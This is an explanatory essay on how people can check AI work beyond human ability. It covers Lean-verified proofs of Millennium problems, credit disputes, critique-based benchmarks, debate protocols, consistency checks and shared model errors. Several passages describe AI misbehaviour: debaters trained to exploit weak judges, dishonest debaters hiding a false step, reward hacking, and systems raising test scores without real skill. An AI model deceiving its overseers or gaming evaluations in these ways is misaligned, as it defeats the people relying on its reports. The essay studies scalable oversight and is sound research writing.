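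A successful check means that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, provided that the file adds no axioms and doesn't use `sorry`, a keyword that lets an unproved claim through. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) points out, people still have to make sure that this statement is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove. If a typing error limits the formal version of a conjecture to whole numbers above 5 and below 3, a trivial proof passes because no such numbers exist, and the conjecture remains open. Definitions can introduce subtler mistakes. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and a claim about positive whole numbers may be false for 0.

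A valid Lean proof also doesn't make an accompanying paper correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate a faulty proof of a true theorem into Lean. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a Lean proof that passed even though the argument it had been given was wrong.

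Bastounis and colleagues explain that this will keep happening when an AI works until Lean accepts something. If the written argument has a gap, the AI has to find a different argument, and nothing in the procedure compares the two. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. The result rules out a program that translates every text faithfully, but experts can still check the translation of one paper.

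### The Navier–Stokes claims

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium Prize problem about them is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents arrived at the proof 88 hours after the first agents started work. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version.

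The official Navier–Stokes problem includes four statements, labelled A to D, and a proof of any one would resolve it. OpenAI's system proved C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people who talk about the problem mean the versions without such a force. So the formal statement can match an official version of the problem without being the version that a reader of the headlines would expect.

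In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (NPR, 2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof but had learned little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, but he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

Bastounis and colleagues then found that the paper and the Lean code don't match. One estimate in the paper requires bounds on four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean theorem requires five more. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. The three researchers don't claim the paper is wrong. One of them, Anders Hansen, believes the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not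 add up*.

If the formal statement is right, the mismatch barely weakens the claim that an AI system solved the problem, because one valid proof is enough. It matters more to a mathematician who wants to use a lemma from the paper. That lemma may have no formal proof, so it needs the same scrutiny as any other unrefereed work.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper that makes a stronger claim, of a singularity with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate the pair had not yet released. *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, also in Hindustan Times, reports that nobody outside the team had checked the claim.

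On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and confirmed every step. Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all those programs had unnoticed bugs. Someone also has to confirm separately that the code states the real hypothesis, and Hindustan Times reported soon afterwards that nobody outside the team had yet said they had done so. The hypothesis is short, so reading the formal statement and its definitions should be far easier than reading the proof. James Maynard of the University of Oxford put his confidence at 98% or 99%.

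### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, an unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, and they belong to 372 groups of related results. If each group corresponds to one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems. That success rate would be remarkable for open problems, but it's difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the other 91% were. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too.

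Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and the other two relied on it. It also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae credits experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the issues in an internal audit.

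Three of the 722 papers (0.4%) had been withdrawn, but the error rate is unknown because nobody had carefully read all the rest. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI's outside advisory group of mathematicians had not endorsed the findings at the time of release.

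Opinions of the writing vary. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop". Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found the papers he looked at better at citing other people's work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague couldn't make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. If specialists can't read a proof and there is no Lean version, nobody can yet tell whether it is superhuman work or nonsense.

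OpenAI's claim about another Millennium problem is even harder to assess. On 26 October, it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. But it kept the 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them. Until OpenAI releases the proof, outsiders can rely only on the company's statements and whatever the committee reports.

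### Correct, new and beyond human ability

A proof checker doesn't test whether a result is new. In 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site means that he doesn't know of a solution (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which is useful work but not new mathematics.

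FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) within the fixed budget, and reportedly five (7%) over all attempts. These low scores may be stronger evidence of superhuman ability than a score near 100% on an ordinary exam, where people have already solved every problem. If the 68 problems were all truly open, nobody had solved any of them when they were chosen.

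However, humans may be able to solve a problem that nobody has solved yet. Some problems stay open because few people have tried them. By contrast, generations of leading mathematicians worked on the Riemann Hypothesis. Even so, months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared with other mathematicians a 900-page draft proof written without AI assistance. They were still going through it in late November. If it is correct, humans could solve the problem without AI, though the AI-assisted proof could still be evidence of superhuman speed.

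Solving one problem is also little evidence of breadth. Understanding AI points out that a system that proves famous conjectures may be unable to plan a wedding.

### What the system was told

Even when a discovery credited to an AI is correct and new, people may have supplied the most important part. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Laboratory tests could show whether the enzymes work as described, but not who had the idea.

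How much credit a system deserves depends on how much of the search remained when it started. A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible combinations, so a program that opens it in ten tries has been extremely lucky or very clever. But if someone told it the first three digits, it had only ten combinations to try. In research, a remark such as "look at this family of proteins" could reduce the search just as much, but nobody can count the possibilities it rules out.

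The Navier–Stokes proof led to a similar dispute. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes it as being about whether researchers can trust AI companies' tools with unpublished discoveries. Buckmaster and Alpöge, who were working on related problems, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. But it said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

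By OpenAI's account, the agents also had help that nobody disputes. The effort began after a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and evidence that a problem is solvable helps in deciding where to use computing power. The company told different groups of agents which version of the problem to attack, gave them an earlier AI solution to a related problem, and passed useful ideas between groups. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

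Human mathematicians build on other people's work too, so using a published strategy doesn't disqualify a system. A fair comparison would give human specialists the same hints, papers and rumours and see how far they got in the same time. That requires outsiders to know exactly what the system received. OpenAI told Scientific American that it had produced nearly every October paper with a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't release the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results.

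The record may also show that a person and the system shared the work. Alpöge says that he chose the approach to the Riemann Hypothesis and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and he admits that he is not yet an expert in those parts. This proof would not count under a definition that requires the system to work alone, but it would count under one that requires only that the system do intellectual work its human partner couldn't have done, if Alpöge couldn't have done those steps himself.

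### Strategy, policy and long-term advice

Many important tasks have no rules that determine a winner, no early outcome and no statement to prove. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives the example of choosing which of several drone designs would contribute most to Ukraine's war effort. Tom Reed argues that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre couldn't tell whether they were getting better at such tasks, and would instead raise their scores on tests that only approximate them. Even programming tests have this problem. Reed cites a finding that the programmers responsible for real projects would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

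Reed concludes that only tests by voters, customers and the economy count, so systems will have to learn these skills through real-world use. The argument is weaker where a simulation is accurate, as for board games, or where skills carry over from one field to another. Voters and customers also judge by preference, so all the limits of the formula above apply to them. An election shows which policy people preferred when they voted, which may have been the worse one.

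Waiting for the economic results doesn't help much either. Suppose an AI adviser's policy raises a country's growth by 0.2 percentage points a year, while growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 points. Even if economists knew exactly what average growth would have been without the policy, and the years were independent, a lead of two standard errors would take

(2 × 2 / 0.2)² = 400 years

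of data. Over a century, an extra 0.2 points a year would make the country about 22% richer, so the advice would be extremely valuable and still almost impossible to verify from its results. Trying the policy in many countries would shorten the wait, but only if their governments agreed to follow the advice and their economies didn't all rise and fall together.

A tester can check some parts of such advice. A program can verify the arithmetic in a pension plan, and the plan's predictions about next year's revenue can be compared with what happens. A system that gets these wrong is a poor adviser. But two plans can pass both checks when one raises the retirement age and the other raises taxes. Which is better depends on how people will live and work thirty years from now, and on how much weight to give the interests of the young and the old.

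## Judging answers that no one can check in full

Nobody can confirm that a thirty-year pension plan is the best one available, but a single arithmetic mistake is enough to show that it needs correcting. A clearer example from mathematics is the false claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The formula gives primes from n = 0 to n = 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which anyone with a calculator can confirm is 41 × 41. If the claim had been true, proving it would have required an argument that covered infinitely many numbers.

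A judge who can't assess a whole answer may still be able to confirm an error once someone points it out, and several methods for judging superhuman work rely on this. Finding the error is a separate task and can be very hard.

### Where one error settles the matter

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) define a "witness" as anything that proves an answer wrong and that a judge can check by reading only a small part of the answer. How much a witness can show about an answer depends on the task.

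| Task | A possible witness | What no witness settles |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | a step that doesn't follow from the one before | whether the theorem is interesting |
| Computer program | an input that produces the wrong output | whether another design would be easier to maintain |
| History essay | a cited book that doesn't exist | whether its interpretation is the most convincing |
| Pension plan | a sum that doesn't add up | how to weigh the young against the old |
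| Short story | a character who dies twice by accident | whether the story is any good |

The last column matters more towards the bottom of the table. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that creative writing and other open-ended tasks can have several valid outcomes, whose quality depends on context, preferences or long-term consequences. Some factual claims also come without a specific example to check. If a chemist claims that some compound she can't name will cure a disease, the failure of any one compound doesn't refute her.

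A second-best plan may contain no errors. To show that it is second best, someone would need a better plan and would then have to compare the two, which is the problem that looking for errors was supposed to avoid. Finding errors can therefore show that a system is wrong less often than people are, but it is much less useful for showing that one error-free hospital design is far better than another.

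### Critics instead of an answer key

Marro and colleagues developed a way to compare models when people can no longer mark their answers. They call this situation the "post-comprehension regime", and it begins when at least one of four conditions holds:

- People can't reliably write questions that are hard enough for the leading models.
- There are no trustworthy answer keys, because people can't practically verify even an answer that a model proposes.
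- People can't evaluate a whole answer.
- Difficulty labels lose their meaning, because people can't tell a hard question from an ambiguous or faulty one.

Marro and colleagues replace correctness with "critique-resilient correctness". An answer counts as correct if none of a given set of critics can produce a valid objection to it within a fixed budget. A judge, also on a limited budget, upholds each objection, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. The judge must never uphold an invalid objection. If that requirement is met, an upheld objection proves the answer wrong, but an answer with no upheld objection may still contain errors that these critics failed to establish.

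Critics can object that an answer is wrong, that the question is faulty, or that the answer is too obscure to check. Without the objection to obscurity, a system could win by submitting a thousand pages that nobody can follow. But this objection also allows critics to reject a correct proof because its author left out too many steps. A paper as hard to read as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof might fail this test even if every line is right.

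The procedure has two stages. In the first, a model writes a question and its own answer, and every other model may object to either. A single upheld objection removes the question. This stops a model from winning with impossible questions, because it must be able to answer its own questions.

In the second stage, another model answers the question or gives up, and giving up counts as a loss. The model that wrote the question then accepts the answer or objects to it. After an objection, the two models can debate for up to five turns each, and a panel of uninvolved models votes. If the vote is unanimous, the verdict stands. Otherwise, people use the debate to help them rule on the specific objection only.

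The results feed into a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which a system's opponent is the question:

Pr(success) = σ(β − θ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here β is the answering model's strength and θ is the question's difficulty. The model succeeds half the time when β equals θ, 73% of the time when β is 1 higher, and 95% of the time when β is 3 higher. Nobody has to label the questions by difficulty, because the fit estimates it from which models failed them. Marro and colleagues also split θ into α + δ, where α is the question author's general strength as a "benchmarker" and δ is how far this question differs from the author's others.

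They considered giving each model a third rating, for its skill as a critic, but it can't be estimated from the results. When an answer survives criticism, the results don't show whether the question was easy or the critic missed a mistake. The benchmarker rating therefore combines skill at writing hard questions with skill at catching wrong answers.

### Eight models and 44 disputes

Marro and colleagues tested the method on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model had to write a question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. Of the 352 intended questions, 271 passed the first stage, including all 44 from each of the four strongest models but only 8 from GPT-3.5. The seven other models tried each question that passed, which gave 1,897 results. The answering model won about 65% of the time.

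The ratings were stable. Ratings fitted to four-fifths of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the results on the remaining fifth, compared with 65% for always predicting that the answering model would win. The ratings also largely agreed with the models' rankings on three human-written mathematics contests, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match.

That match is less impressive than it looks because the eight models fall into two widely separated groups. On the AIME contest, for example, four models scored at least 89% and the other four at most 20%. A ranking that put the strong four above the weak four but ordered the models within each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76. So the method can clearly tell strong models from weak ones, but these correlations are only modest evidence that it can order models of similar ability.

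Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with weaker models, to simulate people judging systems cleverer than themselves. The rankings barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.98, even when GPT-3.5 was the adjudicator. However, the question's author had accepted most answers without objecting, and the panel had unanimously upheld most of the objections. People had therefore ruled on only 44 disputes about answers, or 2.3% of the results, so even random rulings could have changed few results.

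One published dispute shows why agreement on the ranking isn't enough. A critic pointed out that an answer had confused the trace norm with the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, two measures of an operator's size, and the answering model admitted the mistake. Five judges upheld the objection, but GPT-3.5 voted against it after writing that it was valid.

A separate check, which used the much stronger GPT-5.4 in place of an answer key, supports the asymmetry better. GPT-5.4 judged that GPT-3.5 had answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but the two models agreed on 95% of their verdicts on critiques. If GPT-5.4 was usually right, judging an objection seems far easier than answering the question, at least in mathematics.

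### Surviving is not the same as being right

GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question and judged 160 pairs, or 4.2%, incompatible. If those judgments were right, each of the 160 pairs contains at least one wrong answer that the critics had failed to refute.

How much survival is worth depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Suppose a share p of answers is right, and critics catch a wrong answer with probability d and never reject a right one. The share of survivors that is right is then

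p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

| Answers right before criticism | Critics catch 50% of wrong answers | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 94% | 99% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

The bottom row matters most for work beyond human ability, if most attempts at that work fail. In that row, even if critics catch 90% of mistakes, more than nine in ten of the answers they pass would still be wrong.

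Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *UQ*, for which they collected 500 unsolved questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Most are on science and mathematics, with some on subjects such as history and science fiction. They started from about three million unanswered questions and kept only those at least two years old with many views and votes. Models and then people removed questions that seemed easy, vague or impossible to settle.

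Because there is no answer key, models serve as "validators" to rule out wrong answers before people look at them. The validator first tries to work out the question from the answer alone, to see if the answer addresses what was asked. It then checks facts and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct. Each stage is repeated, and an answer must pass every time.

The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3-pro, passed on 75 questions, or 15%. Across all the models, 144 questions had at least one answer that passed. People checked answers to 91 of these questions and found correct ones for 10, or 11%. The true share may be higher, because it is easier to prove an answer wrong than right, so wrong answers were more likely to be among those checked. A common fault was citing references that don't exist. A person with a search engine could discover this in a minute, but the validators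 weren't built to browse the web.

Nie and colleagues also tested the validators on 500 answers to exam questions whose solutions they knew. The most precise validator was 85.4% accurate, but rejecting every answer would have been 87% accurate, because only 65 of the 500 were right. This validator passed 40 answers, of which 16 were right, and rejected the other 49 right answers. A precision of 40% is still useful for deciding what an expert should read first, but it is too low for scoring models. The validators' rankings of the models also varied erratically from one validator to another.

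According to UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, GPT-5's answers had passed on 88 questions by June 2026, more than any other model's on the site's leaderboard. People had confirmed none of those answers as correct. The leaderboard doesn't show how many they had checked, so the zero could reflect a lack of reviewers rather than a lack of right answers. The total number of solved questions was still 10.

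Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* also has a set of open problems, limited to those for which a program can verify a proposed solution. The scores are therefore trustworthy, but the set of tasks is narrower and includes no history or science fiction.

### Debate before a weaker judge

A judge can also watch critics argue with the system. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed "debate", in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. The researchers hoped telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one.

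They supported this with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads a single written proof can settle only questions whose answers have short, checkable proofs. The same judge, hearing two perfect debaters, can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Theorists believe that this second class of questions, called PSPACE, is much larger than the first, though nobody has proved it.

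A board game that lasts 40 moves, with two options at each move, has 2^40, or about a trillion, possible games. That is far too many for a judge to check to find out whether the first player can force a win. In a debate, one debater chooses the first player's moves and the other chooses the second player's. The judge watches this one game, and if both debaters play perfectly, its result shows whether the first player can force a win.

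But playing perfectly might require a debater to search all trillion games. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed "doubly-efficient" debates to remove this requirement. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) summarise the guarantee in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computing, which grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem, and a dishonest one gains no advantage from using an exponential amount.

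The guarantee depends on conditions that real work may not meet. It requires an honest procedure of manageable length that leads to the right answer, with steps the judge can check one at a time. The judge must also rule correctly on the step in dispute. Nobody has written down such a procedure for determining which drone design will help most in a war.

Another difficulty is the "obfuscated argument", in which a dishonest debater presents, say, 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to point to the mistake. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proposed another protocol, prover–estimator debate, to reduce this risk.

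### What debate does for real judges

Experimenters usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer to a weaker judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sums up experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate with debaters than with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In several of these experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, so debate may have helped mainly by giving the judge quotations from it.

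Elasky and colleagues removed both of these features. A strong model proposed a solution it believed was correct, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem. The tasks were programming problems and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so the researchers knew the correct verdicts. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

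| Debaters and judge | Task | Change from consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2, not significant |

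Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate failed. The gpt-oss judge verified solutions itself in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. When a critic was present, the judge started summarising the argument instead of checking it.

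Almost all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. So the benefit came from the critic pointing to a possible error, which is the same asymmetry that Marro and colleagues use. Elasky and colleagues had only five pairings, so they present their explanation as a hypothesis. The explanation is also hard to apply to superhuman work, because a tester needs known answers to find out whether the critic is better than the judge.

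In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both people and models as judges, and collected 507 human judgements. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read three short turns from each side, and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

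| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, with weighted voting after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate significantly improved people's accuracy, but a single adviser did not. However, accuracy with debate rose from below the 50% expected from guessing to only 57.6%, which is still poor. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

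Results for model judges were mixed. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance (p = 0.068), but most model judges gained nothing comparable to what people gained, and larger panels didn't help significantly. When similar judges deliberated together, those in a correct minority abandoned the right answer more often than those in a wrong minority adopted it. This pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

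Debate may become less reliable as the gap between debater and judge grows. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Engels and others of four ways for weaker models to oversee stronger ones. Debate had the highest success rate for a given rating gap, but every method did worse as the overseen system became stronger. Training can add to the problem by teaching debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which this happened, although debate training also improved accuracy in mathematics. In another study from the same year, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly.

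### Contradictions

A judge can find some errors without a critic, because a system may contradict itself. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a treaty will pass by June and a 45% chance that it won't, the two add up to 115%, so at least one is off by 7.5 percentage points or more. The judge can work this out without knowing whether the treaty will pass.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using such checks on systems whose answers people can't mark. They found contradictions in three fields:

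- A chess program gave opposing evaluations of boards that were equivalent under the rules.
- GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse again, although a record can only improve.
- An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

In the chess example, a program can beat every human player and still make a mistake that a beginner can recognise. Consistency checks may also help people judge long-term advice. If an economic adviser recommends a later retirement age after someone converts all the figures from euros to dollars, something is wrong with the advice, even though nobody knows the best retirement age.

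The method works only if the chosen rule must hold. The rule about dollars and euros is beyond dispute, but the one about bail depends on a view of how courts should treat a criminal record. A contradiction also shows only that some answer contains a mistake, not which one or how much the mistake matters.

Passing the checks is weak evidence of being right. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance always satisfies the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. A chess program that rates every position as equal always gives equivalent positions the same evaluation. A more capable system could have a detailed, coherent view of the economy that follows from one false assumption. And if developers train a system to pass the checks, it may become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

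### Errors that models share

All of these methods work better if the system, its critics and its judges make different mistakes, but models often make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models guessing independently among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.

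A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote missed an available correct answer on 14.1% of the questions.

Better models don't seem to solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and found that this happens more often when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. The questions may explain some of this, since a wrong answer that is nearly right can mislead any capable model. But a judge who relies on agreement is misled whether the models' errors match because of the training data or the questions.

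Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automatic grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they used more computing. Possible causes include similar training, overly literal reading and reluctance to award top grades, but the data couldn't separate them. That last cause would be a particular problem for recognising superhuman work.

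*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same mistakes. No fixed rule for combining their votes worked best in every case, because the best rule depends on which errors the judges share as well as how many.

Shared errors weaken a group of critics just as they weaken a group of judges. Suppose seven critics each have a 50% chance of noticing a mistake. If their chances are independent, all seven miss it less than 1% of the time. But if none of them can notice one mistake in five, about 20% of mistakes go unnoticed, even if each critic still catches half of all mistakes.

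Marro and colleagues compared pairs of surviving answers. Among the four strongest models, at most 0.4% of pairs were incompatible, compared with 14% to 18% of pairs that included GPT-3.5. They take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers survive as models improve. That may be true, but two models that make the same mistake also give compatible answers, and a third model that shares the mistake would not detect it.

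## How forecasts and public claims turn definitions into verdicts

Someone who forecasts AGI by 2030 needs a way to tell in 2030 whether the forecast was right. Forecasting sites therefore replace the definition with a list of tests and a procedure for deciding whether a system has passed them. The forecast is then about those tests, which may differ a good deal from what readers understand by "AGI".

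### Four tests, one of them an old video game

Anthony (2020) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus the best-known question of this kind, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The question requires "a single unified software system" (Metaculus, 2023) that can do four things a typical college-educated person finds easy.

| Task | Interface | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | typed text | the human judges of the test |
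| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | text | an answer key |
| Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT | images of the exam pages | an answer key and the students' scores |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | the game's screen and standard controls | the game |

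The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases to see that "it" means the trophy.

"Unified" means that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress during the game. This stops developers from simply joining four specialised programs together, but they could still train one model on these four tests, and that model might be able to do little else.

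Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (February 2026) reported that, by the count of Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, only the Atari game remained to be passed. Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT. The question requires one system to do everything, and these are three different models, although newer models can presumably do all three.

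The Turing test is also less settled than the count suggests. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute chats, interrogators mostly made small talk, and they judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than the real people. Metaculus's administrators have read the Loebner criterion more strictly, noting that judges in past contests asked the chatbots Winograd questions.

A system has to pass every test, so the date depends on which test is passed last. If Mollick's count is right, people forecasting weakly general AI are now mostly predicting when someone will get a general-purpose model through an old video game and publish the result.

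### A model Ferrari

Metaculus also has a question about the "first general AI system". *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, reproduces the Metaculus criteria.

| Task | Interface | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test | text, images and audio files | the human judges, while Metaculus decides if the test was well designed |
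| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent | a robot and human-readable instructions | not given; the assembly must be "satisfactory" |
| Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a question set by Hendrycks and others | text | an answer key |
| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | text | test programs |

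In an adversarial test, the judges ask difficult questions designed to favour the humans and expose the machine. This is much harder than Jones and Bergen's version. The model car task requires physical skills, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out of their definition of AGI. Even a perfect system could fail the third test if more than a quarter of the answer key for one subject were wrong.

The question resolves as soon as a system demonstrates all four abilities, its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it has them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decides by majority vote. A company could therefore settle the question without building a model car if people found its statement credible, though the rule doesn't specify which people.

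Some forecasters doubt that a system meeting these criteria should be called AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives a 76% chance that it shouldn't, though on very little trading. One concern raised there is that a rigid model that can't develop new capabilities for itself might pass. The market's creator will decide the outcome by whether they feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

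Another market adopts a research definition almost unchanged. In Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, AGI arrives when a system that scores above 95% across Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains is available to outside customers. The original definition requires 100%. The lower threshold lets a system lose almost half the marks in one domain, but a zero like GPT-5's in long-term memory storage would still rule it out. Hendrycks and colleagues, or a third party using comparable methods, must announce the score within six months of the model's release, so even a system capable of passing can't settle the market if nobody scores it in time.

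### How much of the gap comes from the definition

Metaculus's medians have changed a lot. The table compares an October 2025 copy of Anthony's question page with Metaculus's July 2026 list and a newer copy from Metaculus dated 26 October 2026.

| Question | October 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | October 2027 | August 2028 | September 2027 |
| First general AI | June 2033 | October 2032 | November 2030 |
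| Months from weak AGI to the first superintelligence | 32.8 | – | 28.1 |

In the latest copy, the middle half of the forecast for general AI runs from March 2028 to October 2036, so the median alone leaves out a lot of uncertainty.

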